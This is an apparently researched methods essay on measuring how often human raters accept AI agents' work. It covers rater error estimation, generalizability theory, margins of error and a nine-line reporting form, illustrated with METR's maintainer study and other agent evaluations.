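Sometimes no work of known standing exists. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' error rates from their verdicts alone. Walter and Irwig describe one of their examples, in which five anaesthetists judged whether patients were fit for surgery and nobody had the right answers. For accept-or-reject verdicts by three raters on the same patches, the method works like this:

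1. Take the majority verdict on each patch as its provisional label.
2. Compare each rater's verdicts with the labels to estimate that rater's false rejection and false acceptance rates, and count the share of patches labelled acceptable.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each patch is acceptable, given who accepted it and who rejected it.
4. Estimate the rates again, counting a patch with a probability of 80% as 0.8 of an acceptable patch and 0.2 of an unacceptable one. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

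Step 3 is where a careful rater's vote gains weight. Let t be the estimated share of acceptable patches, and let r and a be each rater's false rejection and false acceptance rates. If raters 1 and 2 accept a patch and rater 3 rejects it, the calculation compares

good = t × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × r₃

bad = (1 − t) × a₁ × a₂ × (1 − a₃)

and the probability that the patch is acceptable is good / (good + bad).

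Estimating the raters' error rates and the share of acceptable work from the verdicts alone takes at least three raters if all the work comes from one group. Three raters have two error rates each, so with the share of acceptable work there are seven unknowns. Their verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, which leaves seven independent frequencies. Two raters give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Walter and Irwig note that two raters are enough if they judge work from two groups with different true shares of acceptable work and their error rates are the same for both groups. When the groups are the work of two agents, this means assuming that the raters' error rates are the same for both agents, which was not true for Fiedler's biology questions.

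Walter and Irwig apply the model to three readers who examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, and none saw it in 1,513. By majority vote, 4.5% of the men had the condition, but the model's estimate is 5.4%. The readers' estimated rates of missed cases are 24%, 36% and 25%, and their estimated rates of false alarms are 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0%. A majority vote counts a man as free of the condition if only one reader saw thickening, but his estimated chance of having it is 27% if that was the first reader and 6% if it was the second.

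The rates of missed cases have standard errors of 11 to 17 points, because only about 92 of the men had the condition. The Remote Labor Index also had three raters for each deliverable, so an evaluator could fit this model to its verdicts. But a majority of raters accepted only about 25 of the original 1,440 deliverables, too few to estimate how often each rater rejected good work.

The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently given the true label. The shared errors described in the previous section violate this assumption. Suppose 50 of 100 patches are acceptable, and three raters all accept those 50 plus the same 15 bad patches, because none of them checks where the fault lies. They all reject the other 35. Dawid and Skene's model estimates that 65% of the patches are acceptable and that the raters never err, although each accepts 30% of the bad patches. A fourth rater with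 the same blind spot would provide enough data to test the model's fit, but the model would fit perfectly and its estimates would not change.

When some raters share errors, a rater who doesn't share them can also seem less accurate than they are. The first and third X-ray readers had similar estimated error rates, and the second seemed less accurate. Walter and Irwig point out that the same data could arise if the first and third readers shared mistakes and the second did not. In that case, an evaluator who gave the second reader less weight could be discounting the most independent opinion.

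Automated judges are especially likely to share errors because, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes, they share training data and model families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine is worth about as much as two independent judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three judges, two of them trained on much the same data. In that case, a method that assumes independence counts the agreement between those two as two pieces of evidence and picks the wrong label, even when given each judge's correct error rates.

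Raters' errors can fail to be independent even when the raters have nothing in common, because some items are harder than others. Most raters will judge an obviously broken patch correctly, but a borderline one will divide them or mislead several at once. *AGORA* (2026) proves that if quality is continuous rather than divided into separate classes, Dawid and Skene's model retains some error no matter how many items the judges rate. The quality of agents' patches probably is continuous, since METR's maintainers judged many of the human patches they rejected to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

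The verdicts also don't determine which of the model's two groups is the acceptable one, because swapping the labels and the error rates fits them equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fitted the model to AI judges to flag items whose verdicts were likely to be wrong, chose the labels that agreed with the majority. That is reasonable if most judges do better than chance. A few control items would provide evidence to settle the question, and an evaluator can include them in the calculation by fixing their labels at the known values. Planted faults of a kind that all the raters miss would also expose a shared blind spot, which their verdicts on the other patches cannot reveal.

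### When there may be no true label

Both methods assume that each item is either acceptable or not, regardless of what the raters think. That is clearly true of a planted bug, but much less clear for the LOG_WARNING patch, which one competent maintainer would merge and another would send back. If neither has made a mistake, neither has a false rejection rate, and a "corrected" acceptance rate estimates a quantity that doesn't exist. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed procedure has settled their disagreement, but they concede that where people systematically disagree, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgments.

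The uncorrected rate already has a meaning in such cases. If an evaluator draws raters at random from those qualified to judge, 34% estimates how often a randomly chosen qualified rater would accept a randomly chosen piece of the agent's work. Calculating it doesn't require a true label, and someone about to send a patch to an unknown maintainer would want this number. The human baseline is still useful, but it has a different meaning. With rates of 34% for the agent and 68% for humans, maintainers accept the agent's patches half as often as the human ones, but this doesn't imply that half of the agent's patches are acceptable.

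This reading requires that the raters represent the people whose verdicts matter. METR recruited its four maintainers by cold email, and other maintainers of the same projects might be stricter or more lenient. The average also doesn't show how much maintainers disagree. A 34% acceptance rate could mean that all maintainers accept the same 34 patches in 100, or that each patch is acceptable to 34% of maintainers. If a rejected patch were sent to another maintainer, it would never be accepted in the first case but would be accepted about a third of the time in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires at least two independent verdicts on each patch.

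Many acceptance judgments combine a question of fact with a question of preference. An evaluator can ask raters separately whether a patch works and whether they would merge it. By planting bugs, the evaluator can measure how often raters answer the first question wrongly and correct the share of patches judged to work. The evaluator can report the share of raters who would merge the patch without correction, as an estimate of what maintainers would do.

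## How many tasks and raters a stable number needs

An uncorrected acceptance rate depends on which tasks and raters the evaluator happened to sample. Evaluators usually calculate the margin of error from the number of tasks alone, although the sample of raters is often much smaller and limits precision more.

### The parts of a verdict's variance

Psychologists who design tests developed generalizability theory for this problem. According to Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, most researchers date the theory to a 1972 monograph by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, which grew out of work in the 1960s. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) had already extended it to several sources of error at once. The paper treats each observation as a sample from all the observations the investigator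 would have accepted in its place. The average over all of them is the "universe score". An agent's universe score is the acceptance rate it would get if every qualified rater judged its work on every task of the relevant kind.

If an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, a single verdict on an agent with a 33% acceptance rate has a variance of 0.33 × 0.67, or about 0.22. The table divides this variance into four parts, using invented values.

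| Part | Example | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The agent fixes a display bug well but botches a database change, and most raters can tell | 0.080 |
| Rater | One maintainer accepts 45% of the agent's patches and another accepts 25% | 0.011 |
| Task-by-rater | Two equally lenient maintainers disagree about the LOG_WARNING patch | 0.080 |
| Occasion | A maintainer rejects a patch on Monday that she would have accepted on Thursday | 0.049 |

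With these values, kappa between two raters would be about 0.080/0.220, or 0.36, which is close to several of the expert-rater results given earlier.

To estimate the parts, an evaluator has several raters judge the same items and some of them judge those items twice. The agent's work can also vary in quality by chance from one run to the next on the same task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and separates it from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. When an agent attempts each task only once, the task part includes prediction noise.

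### From the parts to a coefficient

More tasks shrink the task part of the error, more raters shrink the rater part, and both shrink the rest. If every rater judges the agent's work on every task,

error variance = task / tasks + rater / raters + (task-by-rater + occasion) / (tasks × raters)

coefficient = agent variance / (agent variance + error variance)

Agent variance measures how much agents' universe scores differ. A coefficient of 1 means the differences between observed rates are all real, and 0 means they are all noise. This version of the coefficient is for judging scores by their absolute level, and Brennan calls it the dependability coefficient in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000).

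Suppose that agents' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the agent variance is 0.010, and that four raters judge 100 tasks:

error variance = 0.080/100 + 0.011/4 + 0.129/400 = 0.0039

coefficient = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.0039) = 0.72

The rater part is the smallest of the four parts in a single verdict, but it accounts for 0.00275 of the 0.0039 because it is divided by only four raters, while the task part is divided by 100 tasks. Using ten times as many tasks raises the coefficient only to 0.78, and no number of tasks can raise it above 0.784. Keeping the 100 tasks and doubling the raters to eight raises it to 0.81.

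The same kind of ceiling limits existing leaderboards for agents. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to automatically scored benchmarks, replacing raters with scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. On the benchmarks it tested, infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153, because models' relative performance depended so heavily on the scaffold.

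These calculations are only as accurate as the variance estimates they use. In *Generalizability Theory*, Shavelson and Webb (1981) call those estimates the theory's Achilles heel because they are unstable at ordinary sample sizes. If four raters' acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the true standard deviation among all qualified raters could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 37 points.

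### What the number is supposed to generalize to

The coefficient above treats both tasks and raters as samples. An evaluator can instead treat either group as fixed, which makes the number look more precise but limits it to those particular tasks or raters. The margins below are for the same 100 tasks and four raters.

| Treated as a sample | What the rate estimates | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and raters | How other qualified raters would judge the agent's work on other such tasks | ±12.2 points |
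| Raters only | How other qualified raters would judge this same work | ±10.9 points |
| Tasks only | How these four raters would judge the agent's work on other such tasks | ±6.6 points |
| Neither | How these four raters would judge this same work on another day | ±2.2 points |

A company whose four engineers approve every change can reasonably use the third row, since no other rater's opinion affects what it merges. A published claim about what "maintainers" would accept needs the first row. Most evaluators calculate the margin from the spread of results across tasks, which gives them the third row even when their claim is about maintainers in general.

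Gleser and colleagues illustrate the difference with two psychiatrists who rated 12 patients on six symptoms of anxiety. The coefficient is 0.77 if the investigator cares only about those six symptoms, and 0.66 if they stand for anxiety symptoms in general. The ratings are the same in both cases, but the second coefficient is lower because it also counts the error that comes from the choice of symptoms.

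### A second rater or more items

Suppose an evaluator can afford 400 verdicts and every verdict costs the same. With the invented variances, the options compare as follows.

| Tasks | Verdicts per task | Raters in total | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4 | ±12.2 points |
| 200 | 2 | 4 | ±11.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 4 | ±11.2 points |
| 400 | 1 | 16 | ±6.8 points |

With four raters, spreading the verdicts over more tasks helps a little, but spreading them over more raters helps far more, even though each person then judges only 25 items. Collecting a second verdict on each item from the same small panel does not reduce the effect of leniency.

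More items are always the better buy when they cost nothing beyond the verdict, because a new item averages out both the task and the judgment, while a second verdict averages out only the judgment. But somebody has to write the task and run the agent. For a fixed panel of raters, moving from one verdict per item to two is worthwhile when

cost of a new item / cost of a verdict > 2 × task / (task-by-rater + occasion)

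where the cost of a new item excludes judging it. With the invented values, the threshold is 0.160/0.129, or about 1.2. FrontierCode's developers spent over 40 hours on each task. If a review takes an hour, a second review is much the better buy, and it still would be if ten agents shared the cost of each task. If the tasks already exist and the agent's runs are cheap, more items win until the tasks run out.

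Brennan gives a real case in which adding tasks helps much more than adding raters. California schoolchildren did five practical science tasks, and three trained raters scored them with a detailed rubric. The raters hardly differed, but a child who did well on one task often did badly on another. Five tasks with three raters give a coefficient of 0.73, while ten tasks with one rater give 0.82 with a third fewer ratings. Brennan attributes the raters' small influence to the rubric and their training. Raters may differ more when they make acceptance judgments without a detailed rubric.

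Studies of AI evaluation seem to disagree about whether to collect more items or more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that system rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on half as many. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make better use of a fixed budget. But its simulations compare two models against a pool of human responses, and matching how people's answers divide on each item requires many answers per item. An acceptance rate is an average over items, so the first study is the better guide for estimating it. Evaluators should still collect second verdicts on a random subset of items, because they can't estimate disagreement between raters without them.

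### Why 296 verdicts can be worth 64

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard approach to uncertainty in AI evaluations, which treats the questions as a random sample. The standard error of a pass rate p on n independent questions is then √(p(1 − p)/n). If questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, results within a group are correlated and the formula underestimates the standard error. Correcting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

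Verdicts from one rater form a group in the same way, because a harsh rater lowers all of them. If each rater judges m items and any two verdicts by the same rater correlate at ρ, Miller's correction reduces to multiplying the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

METR's four maintainers reviewed 296 patches, an average of 74 each. If the correlation ρ between verdicts from the same maintainer is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 73 × 0.05 = 4.65. The 296 verdicts then carry as much information about the acceptance rate as 296/4.65, or about 64, independent verdicts. More patches would barely help, since four raters with this correlation can never provide more information than 4/0.05, or 80, independent verdicts. If the same 296 patches were split among sixteen raters, their verdicts would be equivalent to about 158 independent ones.

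The value of 0.05 is an assumption. It is the rater variance in the invented data divided by the total variance (0.011/0.220), and it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points in raters' acceptance rates. Differences in generosity among the NeurIPS reviewers would produce a similar spread. Even 64 may be too high, because METR's patches are also grouped by task, with several models attempting the same issues.

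The best evidence on raters of a working agent comes from *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), which analysed 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent called Zara and scored by three reviewers. The batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variance in an overall quality index, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. For a yes-or-no flag marking critical failures, adding the reviewer's identity raised the explained variance only from 1.6% to 2.1%.

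The two main reviewers' index scores for the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, yet the reviewer who gave lower scores flagged fewer critical failures. They differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause was too long, and agreed on events, such as whether the video froze. An acceptance judgment is a yes or no, but it often depends on matters of degree, so its correlation could fall anywhere between these two cases. Three reviewers are also too few to show how much reviewers in general vary. The table shows how much depends on this unknown correlation, for 296 items, four raters and an acceptance rate of 34%.

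| Correlation between one rater's verdicts | Design effect | Equivalent independent verdicts | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 296 | ±5.4 points |
| 0.005 | 1.4 | 217 | ±6.3 points |
| 0.05 | 4.65 | 64 | ±11.6 points |
| 0.15 | 11.95 | 25 | ±18.7 points |

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by resampling real ratings. In one dataset, social media comments were split into batches of 20, and the same people rated every comment in a batch. The simulation needed 500 ratings to detect that one model was less accurate than another when it ignored this grouping, and 2,500 when it kept each batch with its raters.

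### When leniency cancels

The design effect applies to an agent's acceptance rate taken by itself. If every rater judges all the models, a harsh rater lowers every model's rate, and most of the harshness cancels when the evaluator compares the models. METR's study comes close to this, because Sphinx and pytest each had a single maintainer who reviewed all the models' patches for that project. Its comparisons between models are therefore more trustworthy than any one model's rate.

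Suppose that in the invented data, 0.009 of the rater part is general leniency and 0.002 is a rater's particular liking for one agent. Suppose also that half the task part is difficulty that all agents share, and that nothing else cancels. The margin on the difference between two agents would be 9.7 points if they shared 100 tasks and four raters, compared with 17.2 points if each had its own 100 tasks and four raters. Miller recommends comparing models question by question for the same reason, though in that case only the difficulty of the questions cancels.

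In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative teamwork, the same four raters scored every submission, so differences in their leniency cancelled out in comparisons between teams. The raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, and Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero because it counts such differences as disagreement. A reliability coefficient that ignores leniency was 0.17 for one rater and 0.44 for the average of four. This is about what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one rating and k is the number of ratings averaged. With r at 0.17 and k at 4, the result is 0.45.

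The cancellation fails when the panel changes between agents or over time. When a stricter reviewer joined the Zara study, the raw index stopped rising, but the adjusted index kept improving by about 0.10 standard deviations a month. Zhang and Esposito could separate the new reviewer's strictness from the underlying improvement only because one reviewer had scored every batch and the new one scored some of the same batches. Using the same raters for every agent also doesn't cancel a preference for one agent's style.

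### No acceptances in two tries

Some evaluations have too few items for these refinements to help. The shadow evaluations of research agents produced two papers, and the reviewers rejected both. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/2), which is zero, even though two rejections don't prove that the agent could never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals are misleading in less extreme cases too. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Grouping the data and applying Miller's correction did not fix the problem in small samples, so an evaluator with four raters shouldn't rely on that correction either.

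An exact limit comes from asking how high the true rate could be before a run of rejections became surprising. If the agent's true acceptance rate is p and the verdicts are independent, the chance of no acceptances in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a one-sided 95% limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails both of two tries, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − √0.05, or 78%. An agent that did acceptable work three times out of four would fail twice in a row about 6% of the time.

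| Tries without an acceptance | Highest rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 50 | 5.8% |

The Remote Labor Index used the calculation in the last row to put an upper limit on its rate of wrong rejections, after its auditors found none among 50 projects. For larger samples of n projects with no wrong rejections, 3/n is a good approximation of that limit.

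Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals wider than necessary. They prefer the Wilson interval, which avoids the collapse to zero, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For no acceptances in two tries, the one-sided upper limit is 58% with the Wilson interval and 63% with the Bayesian one. All three methods give a range too wide to distinguish an agent that never succeeds from one that succeeds half the time.

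### What the reasons for rejection add

With so few items, the reviews are much more informative than a count of the verdicts, because they also show how far the work fell short and why. In the shadow evaluations, for example, both papers scored well below the borderline, so another reviewer would have been less likely to decide differently.

Some reasons also depend much less on who is judging. Anyone can confirm that a paper exceeds the page limit, as both of these did, so differences between raters have practically no effect on that finding. Other experts can check an objection to a paper's reasoning against its text, but they can't check a "reject" given without reasons.

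If a fault appears in two out of two papers, the same reasoning as before gives a lower limit of √0.05, or 22%, for how often it occurs in such papers. This holds only if the evaluator decided beforehand to look for that fault, since any two papers will share some flaw if someone searches long enough.

Detailed reasons don't enlarge the sample, however. METR's staff found 57 faults in the 15 patches they reviewed in August 2025, but one misunderstanding by the agent could have caused several faults in the same patch. The limit on the acceptance rate therefore still comes from the 15 patches. The faults can show which problems a developer would need to fix before another trial.

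## How acceptance results should be reported

Readers can correct an acceptance rate or work out its margin of error only if the evaluator publishes the necessary figures, and many evaluators don't. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveys 55 papers on agent evaluation, 26 of which give no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to cover different failings, and five of them involve no rating at all, so the share across the field may be lower. Human baselines are often missing too. *HumanVQA* (2026) examines reports on 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images, 52 of which have no human baseline. Only one of the other 49 mentions a time limit for the people who took the test.

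### A form with nine lines

An evaluator could supply most of what readers need in a short form.

| Line | What to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | The exact question put to raters and the work's intended use | Reading "a useful start" as "ready to merge" |
| 2. Items | Tasks attempted, outputs judged, outputs excluded or scored without a rater, and any help the agent had | Overlooking failed attempts |
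| 3. Raters | How many, their qualifications and recruitment, and what they knew about each item | Taking four people's views for a profession's, or distrust of AI for a judgment of the work |
| 4. Repeat verdicts | Verdicts per item, raw agreement and kappa, all from before any discussion | Mistaking a habit of rejecting everything for skill |
| 5. Controls | Acceptance of human work and of known-bad items, with counts | Assuming that good work always passes and bad work never does |
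| 6. Criteria | The written standard, its date and every change to it | Comparing rates that rest on different standards |
| 7. Reasons | How many outputs had each fault | Reading poor style as inability |
| 8. Rate | The raw rate, then any corrected rate with its assumptions | Taking an estimate for a count |
| 9. Interval | A range that allows for the choice of both tasks and raters | Counting 296 verdicts from four people as 296 independent opinions |

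Exclusions belong on line 2 because evaluators tend to drop the items that raters found hardest. Suppose raters accept 50 of 100 outputs, reject 43 and can't agree on 7. If the evaluators drop the 7 contested outputs, the acceptance rate is 50 out of 93, or 54%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 50% to 57%. Dropping them also makes the raters look more consistent than they were.

The right coefficient for line 4 depends on which raters judged which items. Caban points out that Cohen's kappa suits only designs in which the same two raters judge every item. Alpha is safer for other designs. For yes-or-no verdicts from two raters, the evaluator can also publish how many items both accepted, how many both rejected, and how many each rater alone accepted. Readers who distrust kappa can then calculate a different coefficient from these counts.

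Caban also proposes minimum values for alpha: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 where a score decides whether a system may be deployed. None of the expert evaluations of agents' work described earlier reaches 0.67. Such a minimum makes sense when verdicts are used individually, for instance as labels for training an automated judge. But an acceptance rate is an average, which can be precise even if each verdict is noisy. In the previous section's invented data, kappa between two raters was only about 0.36, yet 400 tasks divided among 16 raters gave a margin of 6.8 points. An acceptance rate can therefore still be useful when agreement is low, but it needs more verdicts and a wider interval.

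The raw rate comes first on line 8 so that readers can check the correction, and redo it if a better baseline turns up.

### What existing standards require

The most detailed guidance on human grading comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, each worth full, half or no credit. To get half credit on the human grading criteria, a report must give the graders' qualifications and affiliations, describe their instructions, and state whether they graded blind and whether they agreed well. To get full credit, it must also give the number of graders, how many graded each item, how the evaluator recruited them and settled disagreements, and an agreement statistic such as kappa.

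STREAM also requires reports with a human baseline to describe the participants and how they were recruited, give their results with a measure of uncertainty, and disclose any differences between their test and the model's. A report without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. The nine-line form should likewise require a reason for any line left blank.

STREAM doesn't require evaluators to include known-bad items, break down the reasons for rejection, or record changes made to the criteria after grading began, all of which matter for acceptance judgments. The uncertainty measure it requires doesn't have to account for the choice of raters. Its half-credit rule on agreement is also weak, since the freelance raters' 94% would satisfy it. In one example that McCaslin and colleagues offer as exemplary reporting, three graders discussed every question on which their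 scores differed, then excluded the responses they still couldn't agree on, which were 7% of the total. The example discloses the exclusion, but a reader would also need to know how the score would change if those responses were counted.

STREAM covers only reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can still meet the standard, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. Developers also don't yet follow it consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and finds that many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the three.

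The human-baselines checklist by Wei, Paskov and colleagues goes further on one part of line 5. Drawing on that group's work, McCaslin and colleagues advise evaluators to decide how many participants they need with a power calculation, which estimates the sample required to detect a given difference. They draw on the same work to warn that a shortened test for people may not be comparable with the model's. But the checklist mainly covers the people who do the tasks, and an acceptance rate depends just as much on the people who judge the results.

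The main checklist for agents comes from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). It covers whether the tasks and scoring are valid and how developers report the benchmark. Caban reports that its creators applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven, flawed scoring in seven and gaps in reporting in all ten. On one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Such an agent works like a known-bad item, because any pass it gets must be an error. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to its own evaluation of research agents and identifies the lack of a human-researcher baseline as the main gap. The checklist is less useful for organising a panel of raters, since programs or AI models score most agent benchmarks.

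Government guidance from 2026 mostly does not yet cover human acceptance judgments. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers agents but only automated tests, and NIST promises guidelines for other types of evaluation. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, excludes both agent evaluations and expert assessments of professional work, but two of its recommendations are still useful here. Evaluators should check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, and when they refine a scoring rubric after seeing outputs, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Line 6 of the form is for this record.

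NIST has also published statistical guidance that bears on line 9. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the guidance, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can confuse different notions of performance and misstate uncertainty. A broader NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also covers agents, but it provides a method for designing assessments around an organisation's own goals, so it doesn't give evaluators a common form. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions another standard, AEF-1, which concerns the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators.

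*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) covers long real-world tasks, where acceptance judgments are common. It recommends defining the capability under test, recording human interventions, publishing the agent's logs, monitoring runs as they happen, doing trial runs and reporting the cost. The first two correspond to lines 1 and 2. None of the six recommendations covers the number of raters, their agreement or a human baseline.

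### Two published results in the form

The table applies the form to the maintainer study that METR published in March 2026 and to the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues. "Missing" marks information that the published accounts don't include.

| Line | Maintainer study | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | Merge this patch or request changes? | How good is this paper, from 1 to 6, as a submission to a top AI conference? |
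| 2. Items | 95 issues and five models; maintainers judged the 265 patches that passed the tests, and most failed patches counted as rejected without review | Two papers; two pilot runs went unjudged, and a further run tested a second model |
| 3. Raters | Four paid maintainers, recruited by email, who didn't know who wrote each patch but heard that it had passed tests | Authors of the original papers, who knew an AI had written the work |
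| 4. Repeat verdicts | One verdict per patch; agreement missing | One score per paper; agreement missing |
| 5. Controls | Maintainers accepted 32 of 47 human patches; known-bad items missing | Both missing |
| 6. Criteria | Each project's usual standards, minus new tests; review dates missing | A conference review form |
| 7. Reasons | One main reason per rejection | Full written reviews |
| 8. Rate | About 23% on average; about 33% after correction, if maintainers never accept bad patches | 0 of 2; no correction possible |
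| 9. Interval | Allows for the choice of patches; raters and baseline missing | Missing |

Some of these blanks would be easy to fill. METR presumably knows when the maintainers reviewed the patches, and the dates would help anyone who wants to repeat the study under later standards. The agreement figure is missing because METR never collected second verdicts. But it had already planned for peers to look at the reviews, since it paid maintainers a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. If those peers had first judged some of the patches without seeing the original verdict, METR could have calculated an agreement rate for little extra money.

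Kirgis and colleagues also published predictions, which the form doesn't include. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators predicted how the agents would do, and their median estimate of the chance of a weak acceptance or better was 30%. If that chance applied to each paper independently, both papers would fail 49% of the time. Two rejections are therefore close to what the collaborators expected and give them little reason to revise their estimate. Readers can make this comparison only because the team collected the predictions in advance.

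### Which claims a result can support

A result that is too weak for one claim may be sufficient for another, so the evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | Minimum design |
|---|---|
| The agent has done acceptable work at least once | One accepted output that a second rater also accepts independently; a full count of attempts and human help |
| Agent A's work is more acceptable than agent B's | The same tasks and the same raters for both agents, with their names hidden; about 230 tasks to detect a ten-point gap |
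| Raters accept a given share of the agent's work | A random sample of tasks of a stated kind; at least eight raters drawn from those qualified; second verdicts on a random subset |
| Agents are improving | Outputs from at least three dates, shuffled together and judged by one current panel |

One success is enough to support an existence claim, but the evaluator has to rule out a mistaken acceptance. If a rater accepts 5% of bad work, an agent that makes twenty bad attempts will get at least one acceptance 64% of the time. If a second rater with the same error rate must also accept the work, and the two raters' errors are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance falls to 5%.

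Reports should also describe the state of the accepted work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* describes an agent that built a breathing-exercise app and took it through Apple's review for the App Store. People stepped in five times, but only once because of a failing by the agent. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, its store screenshot had visible formatting errors, and the agent had invented a contact phone number. This result is good evidence that an agent can get an app into the store with little help, but poor evidence that it can produce one without obvious defects. Someone would have to test the app to establish that.

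A claim that agents can't do something needs far more evidence than a single failure. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds less than 10% of the time, an evaluator needs about 29 independent attempts without a success.

Ranking two agents is easier than measuring either one, because a strict rater is strict with both. The figure of 230 tasks assumes an 80% chance of detecting the gap and that the two agents receive different verdicts on 30% of tasks. Detecting a 20-point gap would take only about 56 tasks. Several raters are still necessary, since a single rater may prefer one agent's style. The result ranks the agents by how acceptable raters find their work. To claim that one agent's work is more often correct, the evaluator must also check that raters make similar errors on both.

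The number of raters matters more for an absolute rate. With the previous section's invented variances, 200 tasks with one verdict each give a margin of about 12 points if they are split among four raters, and just under 10 if they are split among eight. A rate reported with its margin is enough to support a claim about what raters accept. A claim about how much of the work is good also requires raters to judge items known to be good and items known to be bad, and a claim that the agent matches people requires human work done under the same conditions.

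A trend needs at least three dates because a straight line fits any two points exactly. It also needs a constant standard. METR's maintainers reviewed patches in waves, and each wave mixed patches by different models, so a maintainer who became stricter between waves would have affected the results for all the models. An evaluator who can't judge all the work at once can guard against the same problem by re-rating a sample of old outputs in each new round. The published margin of error on METR's trend doesn't reflect how the trend might differ with models other than the five included.

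### Costly experts and urgent decisions

An evaluator can estimate agreement from second verdicts on a small random subset. This limits the expense of experts' time, which is the most common objection to collecting more verdicts. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a study in which four annotators labelled 12,980 customer conversations, one annotator per conversation. The researchers therefore couldn't estimate agreement, and they recommend that annotators label a shared subset in future. Second labels on 200 conversations would have added 1.5% to the work and, if the agreement rate were 80%, measured it to within about 5.5 percentage points. In a study the size of METR's, second verdicts on 60 items would measure the same rate to within about 10 points.

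A simple random subset works badly when acceptances are rare. At an acceptance rate of 2.5%, 60 items would include only one or two that the first rater accepted. The evaluator can instead collect second verdicts on every accepted item and a random sample of the rejected ones, then weight the results to match the original proportions. The second raters shouldn't know how the evaluator chose the items, or they could guess the first verdict.

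Filling in forms also takes time, so evaluators may not do it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation Cards* that developers have not widely adopted this kind of documentation. Their system compiles records automatically from existing sources, and across 635 benchmarks, the median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields. If evaluators kept a file with one row per acceptance verdict, software could also calculate the numbers on the form, and evaluators would only have to describe the question, the raters, the criteria and any exclusions. Each row would contain the task, the agent, a code for the rater, the date, the verdict, the reasons and whether the item was a control.

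Publishing that file also answers the objection that a form can give false precision. A kappa of 0.36 with a margin of 6.8 points looks authoritative, but both numbers depend on assumptions about the raters. With the individual verdicts, readers can try other assumptions and see how much the results change. They can sometimes also fill in a line missing from the form. METR randomly divided the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers, so if one accepted far more than the other, they probably applied different standards. A file with rater codes would let anyone check this, even if no patch was judged twice.

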